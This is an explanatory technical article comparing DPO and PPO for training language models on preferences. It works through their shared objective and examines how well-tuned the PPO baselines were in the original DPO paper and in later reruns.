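# DPO versus PPO: does DPO's reported advantage survive a well-tuned PPO?

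## How PPO and DPO learn from preferences

Preference training adjusts a language model so that people, or an automated judge standing in for them, prefer its responses. It follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The training data is a set of comparisons, each made of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. In the established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a single score. They then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the language model to produce responses with higher scores.

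*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed training the language model directly on the comparisons, with a classification loss and no separate reward model. In the paper's experiments, direct preference optimization (DPO) beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of movie reviews and matched or beat it at summarization and dialogue. For example, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones on about 61 percent of prompts, compared with 57 percent for PPO's.

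A year later, two groups put more work into PPO and found that it beat DPO, reversing the earlier result. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO did better on dialogue and programming. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO led by an average of 0.7 points across five preference datasets. To explain the results, Xu and colleagues stress PPO's settings and a mismatch between DPO's training data and the model's own outputs, while Ivison and colleagues found that the choice of preference data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The conflicting results on which method is better seem odd at first, because PPO and DPO aim at the same mathematical objective.

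### The objective both methods share

Both methods rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its probability is 0.73, and if it is higher by 2, 0.88. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

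A reward model r_φ is an attempt to recover those hidden rewards from labelled pairs. Developers usually take the SFT model, swap its output layer for one that produces a single number, and minimize

L_R = −E[ log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)) ],

where y_w is the response the annotator preferred and y_l the other one. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead in score.

The second ingredient is the policy π, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training should find the policy that maximizes

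E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy drifts from the reference. A larger coefficient β penalizes this drift more strongly, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and an unpenalized policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

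### One step of PPO

The expectation in that objective is over text the policy generates. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a trainer can't simply differentiate the reward with respect to the model's weights. PPO instead learns by trial and error. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is applied to language models, each token is an action and a whole response is an episode.

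In each PPO step, the current policy generates a response, called a rollout, to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores the finished text. The trainer then converts the score into token-level rewards. Every token receives a KL penalty of −β(log π_θ − log π_ref), where π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy in training and the reference model assign to that token given the text before it. The last token also receives the reward model's score. Suppose a three-token response scores 2, β is 0.05, and the log-ratios of policy to reference model are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4. The token rewards are then −0.01, 0.005 and 1.98.

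Nearly all the reward sits on the final token, which says little about which tokens earned it. For this PPO trains another network, the value model, which predicts from the prompt and the tokens so far how much reward is still to come. Ivison and colleagues initialize it from the reward model, as do Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of OpenAI's early summarization work. Comparing successive predictions gives a surprise for each token,

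δ_t = r_t + γV_(t+1) − V_t,

and the advantage of a token, an estimate of how much better it did than expected, adds up the surprises from that token onward with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + …

Both groups set γ to 1 and λ to 0.95. If the value model predicted 1.2, 1.5 and 1.7 before the three tokens, the surprises are 0.29, 0.205 and 0.28, and the advantages come to about 0.74, 0.47 and 0.28. All are positive, so the update should make all three tokens more likely. (Implementations usually normalize the advantages within a batch first, and they differ widely in batch size.)

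The update itself uses the ratio ρ_t = π_θ / π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the batch. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ),

typically with ε = 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 1.2 times as likely as it was at sampling time, a further increase adds nothing to the objective, and the gradient for that token vanishes. The minimum matters when a token has moved the wrong way. If its advantage is negative and its probability has nonetheless risen by 30 percent, the unclipped term is the smaller one, and the correction goes through at full strength. The value model trains alongside on the observed returns. After one or a few passes the trainer discards the batch and samples a new one from the updated policy.

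PPO therefore limits the policy's movement in two ways. Clipping limits movement within one batch, relative to π_old, which changes with every batch. The KL penalty limits total drift from π_ref, which normally stays fixed. Ivison and colleagues print π_ref in the denominator of the clipped ratio. Taken literally, this would make clipping a limit on total drift, so implementers should use the formula in Schulman and colleagues, which has π_old in the denominator.

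PPO's rollouts take a lot of compute. They took up more than 95 percent of training time in Ivison and colleagues' setup, and Huang and colleagues sampled a million responses per run. Small errors are also easy to make. The reward model gives a meaningful score only at the marker that ends a response, so both groups assign a fixed low score to any response that hits the length limit before reaching it.

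### From the shared objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from the observation that the shared objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z.

Put this expression for r into the objective and the reference model drops out of the penalty, leaving

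β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. It is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

This doesn't yet help anyone train a model, since Z is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only a difference of rewards, and in

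r(y_w) − r(y_l) = [ β log(π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) + β log Z ] − [ β log(π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) + β log Z ]

the two responses answer the same prompt, so the same β log Z appears in both brackets and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* and fitting the labels by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ].

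This is the reward-model loss with r_φ replaced by β log(π_θ/π_ref), which is DPO's implicit reward. Dropping Z does no harm, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They also prove that every family of reward functions related in this way contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided the reference model gives every response a probability above zero.

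For each pair, DPO's gradient pushes up the log-probability of the preferred response y_w and pushes down that of the rejected response y_l, weighted by σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). This weight starts at one half for every pair, because the policy equals the reference model and both implicit rewards are zero. It shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. DPO needs no rollouts or value model.

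### A worked example

For example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 2. With β = 1, the unnormalized weights are 0.5e, 0.3 and 0.2e², their sum Z is about 3.137, and π* is about (0.433, 0.096, 0.471). The table also gives π* for two other values of β.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
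|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 2 | 0.494 | 0.180 | 0.326 | 1.146 | 0.061 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.433 | 0.096 | 0.471 | 1.375 | 0.232 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.248 | 0.020 | 0.732 | 1.712 | 0.722 |

At β = 1, the objective is 1.375 − 0.232 = 1.143 at the optimum and 0.9 at the reference model. Always answering C gives the full reward of 2 but has a KL penalty of log 5, about 1.609, which leaves 0.39.

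At β = 1, the log-ratios of π* to π_ref are −0.143 for A, −1.143 for B and 0.857 for C. Each is lower than the original reward (1, 0 and 2, respectively) by log Z, which is 1.143. Because this constant is the same for all three, the differences match those between the rewards, so A leads B by 1 and C leads A by 1.

DPO reaches the same row from preference labels alone. With these rewards, annotators prefer A to B 73.1 percent of the time. DPO's expected loss on that pair is lowest when the policy's predicted preference is also 0.731, which requires the log-ratio of A to exceed that of B by exactly 1. Comparisons of C with B fix the difference between their log-ratios at 2. Only π* satisfies both conditions with probabilities that sum to one. With PPO, the reward model matches the same preference frequencies and recovers the rewards up to a constant, and an ideal PPO run then reaches the same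 π*.

### When the two methods share a solution

The example implicitly assumed that the optimizer reaches the true optimum, that the comparisons are plentiful and link every response to the others, and that the networks can represent any reward function and any policy. Under those conditions, PPO and DPO have the same solution. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result for infinite data. They show that both methods attain the best achievable value if the reward model's class contains the true reward and the policy's class contains the optimal policy.

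*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPO and DPO have the same optima, however few preference pairs there are and whatever they cover, if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and the policy class contains the solution. But when no comparison involves a particular response, its reward is undetermined under both methods, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that two actual training runs will reach the same optimum.

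The equivalence doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model of human preference to be true. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) considers annotators who disagree systematically. In its analysis, PPO and DPO produce the same policy whenever their β values match, but that policy doesn't maximize the annotators' average satisfaction.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence holds only if the optimal policy itself ranks the preferred response higher, and fails when the reference model favors the other response too strongly. The β = 2 row of the table is such a case. Annotators prefer C to A 73 percent of the time, yet the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.494 and C 0.326. But the policy in that row also minimizes DPO's loss. The loss is lowest when the log-ratio of C exceeds that of A by 0.5, and log(0.326/0.2) − log(0.494/0.5)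 is 0.5.

Yang and colleagues' theorem describes DPO as maximizing the margin by which the policy favors the preferred response more than the reference model does, which is accurate only if all the labels on a pair agree. If the labels follow Bradley-Terry proportions, the loss reaches its minimum at a finite margin. Real datasets often have only one label per pair, which is a problem, but the scores of an unrestricted reward model trained on the same labels would also grow apart without limit. The risk they identify, a large β combined with a badly skewed reference model, also applies to RLHF's optimum, as they acknowledge.

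### Where a measured gap can come from

If two methods have the same solution under ideal conditions, a gap between them in an experiment must come from a departure from those conditions, differences in their inputs, or how the experimenter measured it.

Limited networks are one such departure, and they can favor either method. When the policy class is too small to contain the optimal policy, Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF still finds the best policy in the class, while DPO can fall short even when trained on fresh samples. When the reward model is the limited one, DPO has the advantage because it doesn't use a separate reward model. This case is realistic, since OpenAI's InstructGPT work paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. When both are too limited, either method can do better, unless the policy and reward classes are equally expressive, in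 which case the methods perform equally well.

PPO and DPO can also differ when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce its error to about (k log d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these errors are 1,000/n and about 69/n, ignoring constants. The task is artificial, but Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiments led them to a related hypothesis that judging a response is often simpler than writing one, so a reward model learns more easily than a policy from the same preference pairs.

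Huang and colleagues found direct evidence that the two losses give different results on real networks. They trained reward models and DPO models on the same summarization comparisons, in the same order and with the same learning rate. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than the reward models on held-out comparisons at all three model sizes and across four random seeds. They suspect this is partly because DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to express a difference that a reward model expresses by adjusting one output layer.

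PPO and DPO also differ in their inputs, mainly in where the responses come from. PPO trains on on-policy data, sampled from the model as it learns. Standard DPO trains on offline data, collected beforehand and often from another model. Iterative DPO lies between them. It repeats DPO in rounds, each using new pairs generated by the current model and labeled by a reward model or a test. Xu and colleagues also reset the reference model to the latest model at each round. For programming problems, they sampled five programs per prompt and used test cases to separate correct programs from incorrect ones. When all five failed, they took a correct solution from the dataset.

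| | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses used for training | Collected beforehand | New in each round | New in each batch |
| Training signal | Labels in the dataset | Labels from a reward model or test | Scores from a reward model or test |
| Can use prompts without labelled responses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Value model | No | No | Yes |

Training data can fall anywhere between offline and fully on-policy. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe this range with s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Offline DPO never refreshes that model (s = ∞), while fully online DPO refreshes it after every update (s = 1). They compared these with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a descendant of PPO that replaces the value model with the average score of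 several responses to the same prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with offline DPO scored 53.7 percent on a set of 500 math problems, while the same model trained with either online DPO or GRPO scored between 58 and 59 percent. Much of an apparent difference between algorithms can therefore come from the data used to train them.

Even identical methods can differ in win rate if they use different values of β. If a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model compares responses from the β = 0.5 and β = 1 optima in the table, the β = 0.5 policy wins about 57 percent of the time. In the summarization study by Rafailov and colleagues, human raters preferred DPO's output to PPO's 58 percent of the time. The toy calculation can't show that β caused that result, but without the KL divergence of each policy, a win rate of this size could reflect either a better algorithm or a looser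 penalty.

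## Checking what the original DPO comparison ran

Rafailov and colleagues reported several results comparing DPO with PPO, including the 58 percent preference for DPO's summaries, but the PPO model differed by task. For sentiment, they ran and tuned PPO themselves. For summarization, they didn't say who trained the PPO model. For dialogue, they downloaded a PPO model, couldn't get good responses from it and used another method instead.

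| | Sentiment | Summarization | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-2-large | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Pythia-2.8B |
| Prompts | Openings of IMDb movie reviews | Reddit posts | Single-turn queries from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data |
| Preference labels | Sentiment classifier | Human annotators | Human annotators |
| Judge | The same classifier, at equal KL | GPT-4, checked against human raters | GPT-4 |
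| PPO model | The authors' own, plus a run with library defaults | Same SFT model as DPO, trainer not named | Downloaded, then replaced by best-of-128 sampling |

### Sentiment

Sentiment is the only task with a known true reward. The policy receives the first two to eight tokens of a movie review and continues it, and a pre-trained classifier scores how positive the result is. The SFT model, GPT-2-large fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. Each pair of continuations was labelled by which one the classifier scored higher. With six pairs per opening, this gave 150,000 comparisons, and DPO trained on them directly. PPO used a GPT-2-large reward model trained on the same comparisons for three epochs, taking the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy.

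The original DPO comparison also included two versions of PPO with the classifier itself as the reward. One used a public library's default hyperparameters. The other was a modified version with normalized rewards, 1,024 samples per PPO step and further tuning. The PPO runs with the learned reward model used the same changes.

The comparison took 22 training runs. The authors set DPO's β to 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. For PPO they chose a target KL of 3, 6, 9 or 12, and an adaptive controller adjusted the KL coefficient during training to keep the policy near that target. (Four settings each for DPO, three versions of PPO and one further baseline would make 20 runs. The other two were presumably repeats of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, for which they varied only the random seed.)

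Direct Preference Optimization measured each policy's average reward and its KL from the reference model every 100 training steps. DPO had the highest reward at every KL value, even against PPO trained on the true reward. This is the paper's best-controlled result because it compares policies at equal KL, so a looser KL penalty can't explain the gap, as it could for a win rate reported without KL.

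It also shows that PPO fell short of its own objective. No policy can have a higher expected reward than the optimum π* at the same KL. In the three-response example, a policy with a KL of 0.232 can't have an expected reward above 1.375. PPO with the true reward optimizes this objective directly, while DPO learns only from which of two continuations scored higher and can at best match the optimum. Yet DPO reached higher rewards with the same network, so that network could represent a better policy than the one PPO found. These runs had no reward model, so PPO's shortfall must come from the optimization and not from reward-model error.

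The experiment doesn't show whether PPO is weak in general or only in these runs. The runs already used normalized rewards and a fairly large batch, so reward scaling and batch size aren't obvious causes. But the paper doesn't report PPO's learning rate, the number of passes over each batch, the starting point of the value model, or how many configurations the "further tuning" covered.

The data also suited DPO unusually well. All the comparisons came from the reference model's own samples, and a classifier assigned the labels by a fixed rule, so they had no noise. Neither was true of the human preference data in the other two tasks.

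### Summarization

For summarization, DPO and PPO both started from a GPT-J model that CarperAI, an open-source research group, had fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. The preference labels came from OpenAI's early summarization work, in which annotators compared summaries from a different but similarly trained model.

DPO's 61 percent win rate and PPO's 57 percent are for summaries generated at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. At a temperature of 1, it samples each token according to its predicted probabilities. DPO's win rate held up much better as the temperature rose, while PPO's could fall to that of the base GPT-J model.

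The DPO paper presents this as a sign of DPO's robustness, but it also raises doubts about the PPO run. PPO maximizes the expected reward of responses sampled from the policy, which corresponds to a temperature of 1. A policy that does no better than base GPT-J at that temperature appears to have gained little under the conditions PPO normally trains for. The KL penalty may also matter, because a policy that has moved far from the reference model tends to concentrate its probability on fewer responses and so changes less with temperature. The paper doesn't report the KL of either summarization policy, so DPO's stability could come partly from a looser penalty.

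Twenty-five volunteers, mostly computer science students and recent graduates from Stanford, then compared DPO's summaries, sampled at temperature 0.25, with PPO's, sampled at temperature 0. Each volunteer judged 25 pairs. GPT-4 also judged the pairs, using two different prompts. The simple prompt told it to choose the summary that better covered the important points, and the concise prompt also told it to penalize unimportant detail.

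| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | DPO, 0.25 | SFT model, 0.25 | PPO, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Preferred by humans | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Preferred by GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Preferred by GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO. The DPO paper used the concise prompt for its main results because that prompt generally gave win rates closer to the human ones, and because GPT-4 with the simple prompt favored longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. That choice is reasonable, but the winner still depended on the prompt's wording, even before allowing for sampling error.

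The SFT column gives a rough measure of how good the PPO policy was. Human raters preferred PPO to the SFT model it started from only 57 percent of the time. In *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023), which used the same summarization dataset, human annotators preferred PPO to the SFT model more than 70 percent of the time at 6 billion parameters. If preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's 58 percent against PPO and PPO's 57 percent against the SFT model would give DPO about 65 percent against the SFT model, which is less than PPO achieved in *trlX*.

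That comparison is loose because the base models, annotators and possibly sampling temperatures differed. The PPO policy also did better with GPT-4 as the judge than with humans, beating the SFT model 68 percent of the time with the concise prompt. Still, the human figure suggests the PPO run had room to improve.

The DPO paper also tested both policies on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, without further training. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36 percent of the time at temperature 0, compared with 26 percent for PPO's. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31 and 23 percent. The gap is wider than on Reddit posts, even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit prompts. But both tests used the same PPO policy, so any fault in its training would affect both results.

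### Where the summarization PPO policy came from

Rafailov and colleagues link to the Hugging Face page for the SFT model they used, but give no link, training settings or reward model for the PPO policy. They may well have trained the PPO policy themselves, but their statement of contributions doesn't confirm it. It credits Rafailov with "some of the PPO and reward learning baselines," Sharma with leading model training and evaluation for sentiment and summarization, and Mitchell with training the DPO models for summarization and dialogue.

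The DPO authors may also have downloaded the PPO policy. CarperAI, which published the SFT model, also published *openai_summarize_tldr_ppo*, a finished PPO model for the same task built on GPT-J. It has no model card describing its training, but its page existed by 23 January 2023, when shubhamshinde (2023) proposed a description in *Create README.md*. The DPO paper came later, since it cites a March 2023 release of trlX, CarperAI's training library. But the paper links to the PPO model its authors downloaded for dialogue, and they would probably have linked to this one too if they had used it. The origin of the policy is still uncertain.

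If CarperAI's model was the baseline, two public write-ups from that winter give an idea of how it was trained. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, a tutorial on training GPT-J to summarize with trlX, starts the value model from the SFT model, whereas Ivison and colleagues later started theirs from the reward model. The tutorial also subtracts the score of the human-written summary of the same post from each summary's score. The subtracted score depends only on the prompt, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but subtracting it can reduce the variance of PPO's updates.

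An earlier log, Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, describes a similar run with some weaker choices. That run trained only eight of GPT-J's 28 layers and took PPO's prompts from the development set, which holds 6,447 posts. The final model was the one with the highest mean reward on that same set. Selecting a checkpoint by the reward model's own score risks choosing a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Training only eight layers is less worrying, since Havrilla and colleagues did the same in the summarization runs that beat the SFT model more than 70 percent of the time. It is uncertain whether CarperAI's published model came from either recipe.

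### Library defaults in early 2023

It is also unclear which library Rafailov and colleagues used for the off-the-shelf PPO run in the sentiment task. They cite trlX in the main text, but in the appendix they attribute the run's hyperparameters to TRL, a separate Hugging Face library that inspired trlX.

Hugging Face's *Trainer* documentation lists the defaults for TRL 0.4.1. For trlX, two Weights & Biases logs from January 2023 contain PPO settings for GPT-J. *trlx* records a check of a memory-saving optimizer, and *trlx LORA support* records a test of a method that trains few parameters. The table compares these settings with those that Havrilla and colleagues published later that year and those from the DPO authors' sentiment runs.

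| Setting | TRL defaults | trlX test runs, January 2023 | Published trlX experiments | DPO authors' sentiment PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout batch | 256 | 8 or 16 | Not stated | 1,024 |
| Gradient batch | 1 | 8 | 128 or 256 | Not stated |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00001 or 0.000014 | 0.000001 to 0.000008 | Not stated |
| KL coefficient | 0.2 at the start | 0.2 at the start | 0.005 or 0.01 | Not stated |
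| Target KL | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3, 6, 9 and 12 |
| Passes per batch | 4 | 4 | 4 | Not stated |

The main difference is batch size. With TRL's defaults, PPO samples 256 responses and passes over them four times, updating the parameters after each response, which makes 1,024 updates per rollout batch. Havrilla and colleagues found large batches crucial for PPO. They used at least 128 samples per iteration, which reduced the variation between runs, and reported that larger batches also limited overfitting to the reward model.

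The January test runs used far smaller batches, though they may exaggerate the difference. According to the README for CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X* library, the batch-size setting is per GPU, so a run on eight GPUs would have had a gradient batch of 64 instead of 8. The test runs also generated very short texts and didn't use the summarization setup. But the README advises users who run out of memory to start with a batch size of 1 and all transformer layers frozen, then gradually increase the batch size and unfreeze layers. A user with limited hardware could easily end up with much smaller batches than those that worked for Havrilla and colleagues.

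Advantage normalization, also called whitening, is a less likely weakness. trlX's *Configs* documentation shows that the function that computes advantages normalizes them by default. That documentation follows the library's main branch, so it may describe a later version than the one from early 2023, but Havrilla and colleagues also normalized advantages within each batch and divided rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation. If trlX produced the summarization policy, the advantages were probably normalized unless someone turned that off, but the batch size is more doubtful.

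The original DPO comparison used a rollout batch of 1,024 for the sentiment experiment, four times TRL's default. The paper doesn't report how many of those responses went into each parameter update. If the experiment kept TRL's gradient batch of 1, the updates would still have been very noisy.

### Dialogue

The dialogue task has no working PPO baseline. Anthropic's HH dataset contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in two assistant responses and a label for the one a person preferred. No SFT model was available, so the authors fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses and used the result as DPO's reference model. GPT-4 then compared each method's responses with the preferred responses in the test set.

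For PPO, Rafailov and colleagues used a finished model from Hugging Face, *ppo_hh_pythia-6B*, which reciprocate (2023) had uploaded on 20 January 2023. They tried different prompts and temperatures but never got it to outperform the base Pythia-2.8B model, which has less than half as many parameters.

A fault in that model, or in how it was prompted, is a more plausible explanation than a failure of PPO. reciprocate published the files without a README, so users had to guess the prompt format. The DPO paper also links to trlX's HH example as the model's source. According to trlX's *Examples*, that task trains PPO against a reward model fitted to the HH data, but the instructions are for GPT-J, so they don't document the Pythia model either. Havrilla and colleagues later used the same library to train PPO on the helpfulness part of the HH data. At every model size from 160 million to 20 billion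 parameters, their annotators preferred PPO to SFT at least 60 percent of the time. Havrilla and colleagues also warn that training for too long, or with too weak a KL penalty, causes heavy overfitting to the reward model. Such overfitting could have ruined this checkpoint, but nothing public shows that it did.

Rafailov and colleagues used best-of-128 sampling in place of PPO. For each query, the fine-tuned model generates 128 responses, and a reward model trained on the preference data picks the highest-scoring one. They call this "a rough proxy for PPO-level performance," because PPO would optimize the same reward. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 or better, and it was the only computationally efficient method to beat the dataset's preferred responses.

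The proxy has some merit because it tests the reward model without depending on PPO's tuning. Its win rate also levelled off between 64 and 128 samples, which suggests that sampling more would have added little. But it represents only one degree of optimization. If no two responses tie in score, choosing the best of N gives a KL from the sampling model of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.9 for N = 128. In the sentiment task, PPO's target KL went as high as 12. The experiment doesn't show whether a PPO policy that moved further would have produced better responses than best-of-128, or worse ones by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

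GPT-4's reliability as a judge is also less certain here, because the human study covered only summarization. In one of the DPO paper's examples, the query is "what is 7 plus 2" and the dataset's preferred response is 11. DPO's response gave the correct answer, 9, followed by rambling and invented arithmetic terms. GPT-4 chose 11 and called it accurate.

### How much tuning DPO received

Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO performed as well as or better than strong baselines "with almost no tuning of hyperparameters." On summarization, they write that they "did not meaningfully tune DPO's β hyperparameter" and that the results "may underestimate DPO's potential." Their default settings were a β of 0.1, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.000001, reached after a warm-up of 150 steps. For summarization, they raised β to 0.5 without explaining why.

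These statements support the claim that DPO is easy to use. If DPO was barely tuned, more tuning might have widened its lead. But more tuning might also have improved PPO wherever its tuning was light or unknown, so the gap with both methods well tuned could be larger or smaller than reported.

Light tuning also depends on good defaults. In December 2023, Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* said that DPO seems to need unusually low learning rates, such as 0.0000005. An Nvidia comparison in which PPO came out slightly ahead used 0.000009, which the article described as high relative to more successful DPO experiments. The DPO authors' default was only twice the lower figure. Someone who started from Nvidia's setting might have concluded that DPO needed a lot of tuning. The same article said that PPO's limits were unknown because it was so tricky to work with.

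### How exposed each result is to a weak baseline

A better PPO run could shrink or reverse DPO's advantage in any of the paper's direct comparisons with PPO. The paper's description of its sentiment runs makes those comparisons easier to assess. Better tuning of PPO would not change the two results that don't involve it.

| Result | Exposure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DPO gets more reward than PPO at equal KL on sentiment | Moderate | The authors tuned PPO and tried four KL targets, but even with the true reward it missed policies that the same network could represent |
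| DPO beats PPO on Reddit summaries, 61% to 57% | High | The PPO policy's origin and settings are unknown, and the gap is small |
| PPO loses more quality at high temperature | High | It could reflect poor training or a different KL from the reference model |
| Human raters prefer DPO's summaries 58% of the time | High | Same PPO policy, which beat its SFT model on only 57% of human judgments |
| DPO does better on news articles, 36% to 26% | High | Same PPO policy |
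| DPO matches or beats PPO on dialogue | Complete | The downloaded PPO model failed, and best-of-128 took its place |
| DPO matches or beats best-of-128 on dialogue | None | No PPO model involved, though the result depends on the reward model and on GPT-4 |
| DPO beats the dataset's preferred responses on dialogue | None | No PPO model involved, though the result depends on GPT-4 |

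## Running the comparison again with a retuned PPO

In 2024, Xu and colleagues (in a paper at ICML) and Ivison and colleagues both ran the 2023 comparison again with a carefully trained PPO model.

Neither group reran the sentiment or summarization task, so their results can't directly overturn DPO's lead on those tasks. They do make a weak PPO baseline a more plausible explanation for that lead, because they show what a tuned PPO can do on other tasks. The closest to a rerun is Xu and colleagues' experiment on the HH dialogue data, where the original DPO experiments had no working PPO model.

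### Four tasks with a tuned PPO

Xu and colleagues chose two dialogue tasks and two programming tasks. The dialogue tasks were HH and SafeRLHF. SafeRLHF is a dataset of comparisons in which many prompts invite a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a bomb. The programming tasks were APPS, which has problems at introductory, interview and competition level, and CodeContest, which has harder problems from programming competitions.

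| | HH | SafeRLHF | APPS | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B | Code Llama 7B, 13B and 34B | Code Llama 34B |
| PPO's reward | Reward model | Reward model | Test results | Test results |
| Versions of DPO | Standard and iterative | Standard and iterative | Iterative only | Standard and iterative |
| Main measure | Score from a separate reward model, GPT-4 verdicts | Safety and helpfulness scores from released models | Problems solved within 5 attempts | Problems solved with 10 submissions chosen from 1,000 programs |

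Xu and colleagues ran PPO with large batches, normalized advantages and a reference model that was slowly updated toward the policy. They also worked on improving DPO, although it is hard to compare the effort spent on each method. In the slides for their ICML talk, they recommend careful annotation, another round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers before DPO, and repeated rounds of DPO with fresh answers and labels.

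Unlike the other tasks, the programming tasks (APPS and CodeContest) rewarded PPO according to whether a program passed its tests. This signal is much closer to the real goal than a reward model's score. A PPO win on these tasks is therefore evidence about reinforcement learning with a good automatic check, but little evidence about how PPO performs when its reward comes from human preferences.

### Dialogue

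On HH, Xu and colleagues scored each model's responses with a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. PPO hadn't trained against this reward model, so a high score doesn't just reflect PPO maximizing the reward it was trained on.

| Method | OpenAssistant reward |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.611 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 |
| PPO | 0.718 |

Iterative DPO closed 0.067 of the 0.107 gap between DPO and PPO on this measure, or about 63 percent, without any change to the DPO loss. However, iterative DPO changes both the responses and the source of the labels, so the scores alone don't show how much each change contributed.

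Reward scores have no natural unit, so it is hard to tell whether a gap of 0.107 is large. GPT-4's verdicts are easier to interpret. GPT-4 compared PPO's and DPO's responses to 100 prompts, with the order of the responses swapped to offset any preference for the first or second position. PPO won 42 comparisons, lost 30 and tied 28.

PPO won 58 percent of the 72 comparisons that were not ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about one time in five. PPO's margin of 12 wins per 100 prompts has a standard error of about 8, so a test with the same proportions would need around 200 prompts for the margin to reach two standard errors. The verdicts alone do not make a reasonable case that PPO was ahead, but they do when combined with the reward scores, which also favor PPO.

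The ranking was similar on the SafeRLHF dataset. Xu and colleagues scored the answers with models released by the dataset's creators and found that PPO was about as safe as DPO and more helpful. The helpfulness score is more informative than the safety score, because a model can be safe by refusing every request.

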